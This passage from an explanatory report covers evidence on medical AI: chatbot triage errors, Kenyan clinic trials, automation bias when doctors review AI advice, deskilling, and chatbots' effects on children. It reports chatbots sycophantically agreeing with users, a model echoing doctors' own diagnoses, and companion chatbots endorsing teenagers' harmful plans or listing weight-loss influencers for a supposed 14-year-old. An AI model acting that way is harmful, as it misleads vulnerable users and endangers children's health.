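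The 52% figure is based on 64 answers about four cases, which covered only two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It therefore doesn't show what share of all emergencies the system would miss. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, the system never recommended less urgent care than was needed. It seems to have had most trouble with emergencies that worsen gradually.

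Reassurance from family or friends could also affect the AI's advice. In borderline cases, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

The test's format may have caused some of the errors, because ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers under the original format. The figure was 50% when patients described the problem in ordinary language and the models answered freely, and 21% when the models received the same descriptions but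 had to choose a letter.

All the free-form answers counted as errors recommended same-day care. Many also told the patient to get help faster if a further check revealed something worrying. A doctor might consider such advice safe for some patients, but not for someone whose breathing is failing. In another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely.

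This team did not test ChatGPT Health, so its results neither show that the product is safe nor confirm the 52% figure. But they show that a percentage from a single test format is a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a newer test, still found large differences between chatbots on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Someone choosing a chatbot can't easily find out about such differences.

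### Fewer errors on paper, but no clear gain in health

The largest studies of AI advice in ordinary care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Penda built an advice tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, into its record system. As the clinician types, the software checks the notes and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

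Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

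Patients' own reports differed little between the groups. In a follow-up call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Some of the fall in errors may reflect better notes instead of better care. The reviewers never saw the patients, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but only began recording the answer after a warning, the reviewers would have counted an improvement that made no difference to the patient. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

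Patients' reports are also imperfect evidence. People who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool against a stricter measure of health in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days and counted treatment as a failure if the patient returned with the same problem, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This is the Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cited against Emanuel's group.

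Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The tool might have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

The notes improved again, and reviewers were significantly more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The investigators attributed no serious harm to the software.

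Better plans could fail to improve health because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Giving antibiotics to a child with a cold is a treatment error, but the cold will still clear up. The error may cause side effects, waste money or help bacteria become resistant, but a two-week count of failed treatments would miss most of these harms.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and estimated that finding modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less for AI to improve. The results are strong evidence against a very large short-term benefit in clinics like these, but they don't show that the advice was useless.

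### Children as patients

Penda's clinics treat patients from two days old, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, so these studies also provide evidence about children. Children can be harder for software to assess because doses often depend on weight, normal pulse and breathing rates change with age, and a parent may have to describe the symptoms.

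In the randomised trial, 38% of the patients were under 18 and nearly a quarter were under five. The researchers found no sign that the tool's effect varied with age. But if treatment failed as often for children as for everybody else, it failed for only about 75 children, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The tool did not clearly change how often clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in children or referred them to a nutritionist.

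Individual cases from the earlier Penda study show what the tool could catch and miss. It detected an unsafe prescription for a newborn, but the clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the warning. It failed to suggest an alternative when a clinician wrongly diagnosed a child with a stomach ulcer. In a third case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool repeatedly advised giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings, which did not display reliably at that stage.

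All of these children had a clinician. The experiment by Bean's team and the AMIE study included only adults, so neither shows how well a chatbot would advise a twelve-year-old who asks about a stomach ache. Many children already ask chatbots such questions.

### How far old results apply to new models

Medical studies take so long that companies have usually replaced a model by the time the results appear.

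| Study | Main model | When the study took place |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 |
| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April to November 2025 |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2025 to April 2026 |

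None of these studies used the leading public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Newer models have generally been better at diagnosis. On the same 70 published cases, for example, GPT-4 found the right or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview in 88.6%. GPT-4o's errors in 2024 therefore don't establish a limit on what chatbots can do now.

But a better model may not solve the problem Bean's team found, because their models could already give most of the correct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far from the most capable model available by the time the Fitbit study ended, yet it became much more accurate when the researchers had it interview people. A new model that relies on users to volunteer the right facts could still miss an illness that an older one would have found by asking questions.

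## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Most rules for medical AI rely on a doctor to catch its errors. Utah requires doctors to approve software's prescriptions before it may issue any on its own, and Illinois requires therapists to approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. These rules make care more accurate only if reviewers correct a good share of the software's errors and leave most of its right answers alone. In experiments, doctors have often failed at one or the other, though some ways of presenting the software's advice seem to help.

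### When review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Suppose that AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and that a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its right answers. Then:

accuracy with review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review therefore raises accuracy only when:

(1 − a)c > aw

This condition underlies the claim by Emanuel and the Khoslas that doctors will make superior AI worse. For example, take a reviewer who corrects half of the errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes one right answer in 20 (w = 0.05). For every 1,000 cases, the results are:

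| Accuracy of AI alone | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer might change to wrong ones. Review stops raising accuracy when the system's accuracy, *a*, reaches c/(c + w), which is about 91% for this reviewer.

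Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the verdict. In the last row the reviewer corrects 10 errors and adds 49. Suppose that the 10 were missed cancers and the 49 were unnecessary repeat scans, and that a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a repeat scan. Review then prevents 100 units of harm and causes 49, so patients are better off even though accuracy has fallen by almost four points. In general, review reduces harm when

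(1 − a)c × H > aw × h

where *H* is the average harm from the errors that the reviewer corrects and *h* is the average harm from those the reviewer adds. At 98% accuracy, *H* must be more than 4.9 times *h*. Severity can also count against the reviewer. A doctor who fixes trivial slips but dismisses correct warnings about rare, deadly diseases could raise accuracy and still do harm.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

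Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how radiologists respond to right and wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. A suggested category appeared with each image. The radiologists believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

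| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column estimates *c*, the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists overcame, which was below half even for the most experienced group. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives *w*, the share of right suggestions they departed from, so a group that rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right has a *w* of 20%. The suggestions alone were 70% accurate on the 40 test mammograms. With these figures, the formula gives about 71% accuracy after review by the most experienced radiologists, a gain of about one point, and 62% after review by the least experienced, which would have been a loss of eight points.

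The experiment probably exaggerates how often doctors are misled in practice, since real systems are wrong much less than 30% of the time and these readings affected no patient. It is less clear whether the experiment overestimates or underestimates *c*. Radiologists who saw many bad suggestions may have become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right, which gives them less reason to check the next case closely.

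Readers may also overlook a cancer because the software has not marked it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly. The study was small, but it compared the same readers under both conditions, so it shows that they missed cancers they could otherwise have found.

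More experienced doctors seem less likely to be misled by false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the software wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings either way. A hospital that assigns checking to its most junior staff may therefore catch far fewer of the software's mistakes than it expects.

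Training doctors to question AI did not stop them from being misled by its mistakes in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. For this trial, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. The others received advice that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the six cases.

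Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have been right in about 62% of those with flawed advice. That is better than the radiologists did, perhaps because the doctors could choose whether to look at the advice. About 70% of them looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician.

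Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Every doctor also received some AI advice, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not how the doctors would have done with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI advice. Accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with none.

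Some errors get past reviewers because people make them too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. An AI assistant listened to every conversation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. Doctors included a right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the suggestions and 62.3% without them. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who never saw it.

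The 17-point gap might be due to chance. The 38.8% is more informative. It suggests that when doctors seem to trust a machine blindly, they have often made the same mistake independently because of the same misleading symptoms. The cases were deliberately hard, which probably raised that figure. Still, reviewers are least likely to catch errors they would have made themselves. Doctors also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by similar amounts whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

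### Doctors with AI, doctors without it, and AI alone

Planted errors show how doctors respond to bad advice. To find out whether AI improves doctors' work overall, researchers have to leave the model's answers as they are. Three American trials did this with versions of GPT-4 and written cases, and also scored the model working alone:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
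| 50 doctors, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 92 doctors, patient care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| 70 doctors, diagnosis with a custom system | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In the first trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors had an hour for up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used it awarded points for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the trial could not rule out a true gain of up to eight points.

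The model could therefore supply a great deal that the doctors using it did not write down. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors asked it poor questions, since the researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the model working alone. Nine of the 25 doctors with access had used such a chatbot no more than once before. The doctors may also have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation, and they call for different remedies. Better software could solve the problem of poor questions, but dismissing good suggestions reflects a high *w*.

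*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* had a more encouraging result. The trial gave 92 doctors five patient cases, revealed the facts in stages, and asked what they would do. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone and significantly better than doctors without it. But graders gave credit for good answers and did not penalise bad ones, which favours people who write more. After the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. The share of answers rated as potentially causing severe harm was about the same, at 7.7% with AI and 7.5% without it. The model seems to have helped doctors think of more good steps without making them noticeably safer.

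Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases as the first trial but changed how doctors and the model worked together. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's assessment before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards.

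When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. This trial's better results suggest that much of the first trial's failure came from giving doctors an ordinary chatbot and leaving them to work out how to use it.

Doctors with AI did not score higher than AI alone in any of the three trials, although the differences in the last two could be due to chance. This supports one of the Emanuel group's points, that adding a doctor has not yet made written diagnosis more accurate than using a good model alone. The trials are weaker evidence about real care, because clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients and summarised the findings. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as a case for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

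Doctors using AI did well in MASAI, a much larger trial with real patients. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to have radiologists read their mammograms with AI or to have the usual two readings. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. But it shows that the dangers in the mammogram experiments need not outweigh the benefits when the software is good.

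Sánchez suggests that doctors use AI better when they can check its advice easily. A radiologist can look at a spot the software has marked and see whether it is suspicious. But to check a proposed diagnosis for a patient with fever, weight loss and joint pain, a doctor has to do most of the work of diagnosing the patient. This explanation fits the trials, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

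A reviewer's *c* may fall if relying on AI erodes the skill needed to spot its errors. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill explains the whole fall, about six in every 100 patients went home with an adenoma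 that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

The study cannot establish that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. Nobody randomly assigned patients to colonoscopies with or without AI once it was available, and those examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The season, the referrals or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found lower detection, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the detection rate with AI as 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% rate before AI was introduced. Either the software helped these doctors unusually little or something besides their skill had changed.

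Other results are more reassuring. At a Japanese centre that put detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms between 2021 and 2023, doctors showed no sign of losing their skill at detection. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that such software raised detection among both weak and strong doctors, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for military veterans. Patients may therefore benefit when their doctor uses the software, even if the doctor has become worse at working without it. The lost skill matters when the software is unavailable or misses something the doctor is supposed to notice.

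Even a modest loss of skill could change whether review is worthwhile. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer in the first table corrects half of its errors and raises accuracy by a net half a percentage point. If deskilling reduced *c*, the share of errors corrected, from 50% to 40%, the same reviewer would lower accuracy by half a point.

Doctors who trained before AI may slowly lose their skills, but trainees may never acquire them, a risk that Liu, Han and colleagues call "never-skilling". For example, a student who asks a chatbot for the possible causes of every patient's breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. A hospital that plans to rely on human review for decades will need reviewers who have learned to diagnose without the system they are checking.

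### What changes the result

The most popular remedy is to have the software explain its answers, on the theory that a doctor who can follow its reasoning will see where it goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning.

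Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A plain answer raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list by 2.5, gains small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their other figures don't support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% if they saw a plain answer. They may instead have accepted more right answers when they saw the reasoning, which lowers *w*. The model also got more cases right when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%).

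The ranked list misled radiologists the most. When its top suggestion was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors routinely write such lists to keep their minds open, so software designers might have expected the opposite.

Warning reviewers about which answers to doubt may raise *c* more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group gave 72 doctors trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light beside each piece of advice. The colour depended on the average rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the lights scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors a model makes naturally,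 because models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors.

Many teachers want doctors to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's, and Liu, Han and colleagues recommend a way of supervising trainees that requires this. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives it little support. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored about the same overall as those who gave their own opinion first, and 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI in that trial was usually right, so being swayed by it usually helped. An independent opinion should be most valuable when the AI is wrong.

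The trial also found that doctors' opinions influenced the AI. When doctors entered their opinions first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the model has largely repeated the doctor's own ideas. Software can avoid this by producing its assessment before it receives the doctor's and showing it only after the doctor has entered theirs.

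Telling doctors that they are responsible may seem an easy way to make them careful. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram experiment, told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that users who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested the idea with 96 doctors in China. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis and could then revise it. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to one of four statements about responsibility:

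| Who was responsible | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% |
| The doctor, fully | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility, with reminders when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Making doctors fully responsible had no visible effect. Sharing responsibility equally may have made them less careful, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the dynamic arrangement clearly helped, perhaps because it prompted doctors to think again when either they or the algorithm had to be wrong. The experiment is a weak guide to real hospitals because each group had only 24 doctors, and they faced no risk of a lawsuit or an injured patient. Still, it provides no evidence that legal responsibility alone makes doctors check decisions better.

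### Signing off many cases an hour

Doctors in these trials had far more time than many real reviewers. Those using AI spent about 9 minutes on each case in the first GPT-4 trial, 13 in the second and 10 to 12 in the third. In the second trial, AI added almost two minutes per case, and each extra minute was associated with a slightly higher score. A reviewer who signs off 60 cases an hour has one minute for each, and none of the trials shows what *c* would be at that speed.

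One minute may be enough to notice that a renewed prescription has the wrong dose, but it is not enough to find out something the software never asked about. A doctor who falls behind can easily catch up by approving and signing every case. The doctor then corrects no errors and introduces none, so both *c* and *w* fall to zero and accuracy is the same as if the AI had worked alone.

Agreement rates can't show whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees with the software 100% of the time, and would help it meet the 95% or 98% thresholds in some of Utah's trials. To measure *c*, a hospital would have to slip in cases it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer stops. To measure *w*, it would have to check whether the reviewer's changes were right.

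Doctors' review time may do more good if they spend it on fewer cases. Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils one right answer in 20. If the reviewer spends a minute on every case, 59 final answers will be wrong, compared with 20 without review. Suppose instead that a warning system flags 100 doubtful cases, including 16 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each. Even if the extra time doesn't make the reviewer more accurate, the review will correct 8 errors and add about 4, leaving about 16 wrong answers.

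Most of the improvement comes from not having the reviewer check 900 cases that were nearly all correct. But this means no doctor sees the four errors that the light missed. If those four are the deadly ones, reviewing every case could still be safer.

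## What chatbots do to children, for harm and for good

A doctor who reviews software's advice may miss its mistakes, but when a child confides in a chatbot, usually nobody reviews the replies. Researchers posing as teenagers have repeatedly drawn dangerous replies from chatbots, especially companion apps. Nobody yet knows how often such replies harm real children. Young people who treat chatbots as friends tend to be lonelier than others, but the loneliness may have come first. The benefits are clearest for software designed for teaching or treatment, though most of the evidence for them covers short periods.

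### Four ways a chatbot might affect a child

Chatbots tend to agree with the people who use them, partly because companies train them on people's ratings and people like agreement. Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that everybody at school hates her. A friend might remind her that two classmates invited her out last week. The chatbot has only her account, and if it simply sympathises, she may become more convinced that she is right. Testers have often seen chatbots agree with invented teenagers like this, but their tests don't measure how the replies affect what real children believe.

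A second worry is human-like warmth. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations between a pupil and a chatbot. In both, the pupil's project group had ignored the pupil's ideas, and the chatbot encouraged the pupil to speak up. One chatbot said it cared and was proud of the pupil. The other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

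The children rated the warm chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and slightly higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64), but found the two about equally helpful. Among those who expressed a view, 67% preferred the warm one and 14% the neutral one. Most parents also preferred the warm one, but 29% chose the neutral one, twice the share among children.

Children who preferred the warm chatbot were more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred the neutral one. Kim and colleagues suggest that vulnerable children may be especially drawn to the warm chatbot. But the differences were modest. On a scale where the average child scores 50, those who preferred the warm chatbot averaged 51 for anxiety, while those who preferred the neutral one were calmer than average at 45. The children also only read the conversations and didn't take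 part in them, so the experiment shows that warm wording makes a chatbot seem closer and more trustworthy, but not that talking to one for months makes a child depend on it.

The third mechanism is constant availability. A chatbot will answer at two in the morning, when a friend is asleep, so a child may lose sleep or stop practising talking to people, which is harder. In a Common Sense Media survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about a third of the teenagers who used companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person. Some teenagers are therefore replacing some human conversations, though the person they avoided might have been a harsh parent or a gossiping classmate. Most experiments on whether regular use reduces human contact have involved adults.

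Finally, children may have a weaker grasp of what is talking to them. In the experiment by Kim's group, younger children trusted the warm chatbot a little more than older ones did, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Understanding that a chatbot is a machine may not protect children much, just as a child can cry over a cartoon while knowing it isn't real. *Debate*, an article on young people's mental health, finds no clear evidence that problematic use comes from believing the chatbot is human, or that reminders that it isn't make conversations safer, though California and New York both require them.

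### Loneliness and what comes first

The 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab found that people aged 15 to 22 who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, companion users had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, according to Pplware. Odds are the number of people who report high loneliness divided by the number who do not, so 70% higher odds mean a less than 70% higher risk. For example, if 25% of non-users reported high loneliness, about 36% of companion users would.

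The survey questioned each person only once, so at least three explanations fit. A boy might spend so many evenings with a chatbot that he loses touch with his friends. He might have lost his friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Or moving to a new town might have left him both lonely and bored enough to try one. The researchers adjusted for some differences of this kind but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

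According to Infobae, David Bickham, the Digital Wellness Lab's research director, said that lonely young people look for connection in chatbots, but he did not regard companion use as a deficit. Other results suggest that human company matters a great deal. The share of young people with high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of in-person friendships rose, but stayed at about 33% regardless of the quality of online-only friendships. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI as a companion, at 42% compared with 26%. Gault reports that 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few of the companion users can have been without friends.

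Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because researchers can see whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 3,800 adolescents in China twice. Those with more mental-health problems at the start were more likely to depend on AI later, but early dependence on AI did not predict later mental-health problems. This supports the view that distress leads children to use AI. However, the study covered AI in general, and a companion chatbot that remembers a child's secrets may affect the child differently from a homework tool.

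Studies of older users are less reassuring. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Its result doesn't prove that talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier, although The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) presents it as proof. The study tracked major events in people's lives, which rules out some other explanations, but it can't rule out all of them because it didn't control who used a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI twice, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans.

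A chatbot may also both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by a chatbot at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. A shy student might feel better tonight after talking to a chatbot but find it harder to join a conversation next month. The researchers also tried a stricter analysis, which separates lasting differences between students from changes within each one, but it did not produce a usable result.

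Randomised experiments assign chatbot use by chance, so their results don't depend on who chooses to use one. The most relevant ones tested adults, and their results conflict. In Mint's *Can AI companions help cure the loneliness epidemic?*, a researcher describes an experiment with about 1,100 people in which daily use of an AI companion reduced loneliness by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale over a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

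The two experiments may disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. The first compared people who used a companion with people who did not, so some of the benefit could have come from having something to do each day. The second gave everybody a daily activity. Neither experiment shows what happens to a 13-year-old over two years, or to the few people who use a companion for many hours a day, who could be badly harmed with little effect on the average.

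The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on AI companions mixed. It finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental-health problem, and notes that systematic studies are lacking. It also suggests that vulnerable people may use AI more and be more likely to get worse from using it. If so, both sides of the argument could be right, since a girl may turn to a chatbot because she is depressed, and the chatbot may then make her depression worse.

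### What chatbots told researchers who posed as teenagers

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations: having suicidal thoughts, having been sexually assaulted, and using drugs. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

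| Paediatricians' rating | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 11% | 73% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The last row is surprising, since companies sell companions as caring friends. It suggests that a parent does not have to choose between a kind chatbot and a safe one. Each chatbot had only one conversation per situation, so the study provides little evidence about any single product, but the gap between the two types is far too large to be due to chance.

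*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested whether ten chatbots would oppose six harmful proposals from invented teenagers. The proposals included dropping out of school and dating an older teacher, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. The two companion chatbots supported 58% of the proposals and the eight that presented themselves as therapists supported 25%, or 19 of 60 responses overall. Every chatbot responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three missed the meaning when a depressed girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity".

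Common Sense Media ran similar tests with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. It tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other services, and its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In August 2025 the group reported on Meta AI, which Meta builds into Instagram and WhatsApp. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations about self-harm or suicide. In another conversation, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described extreme dieting and asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, and the chatbot named ten.

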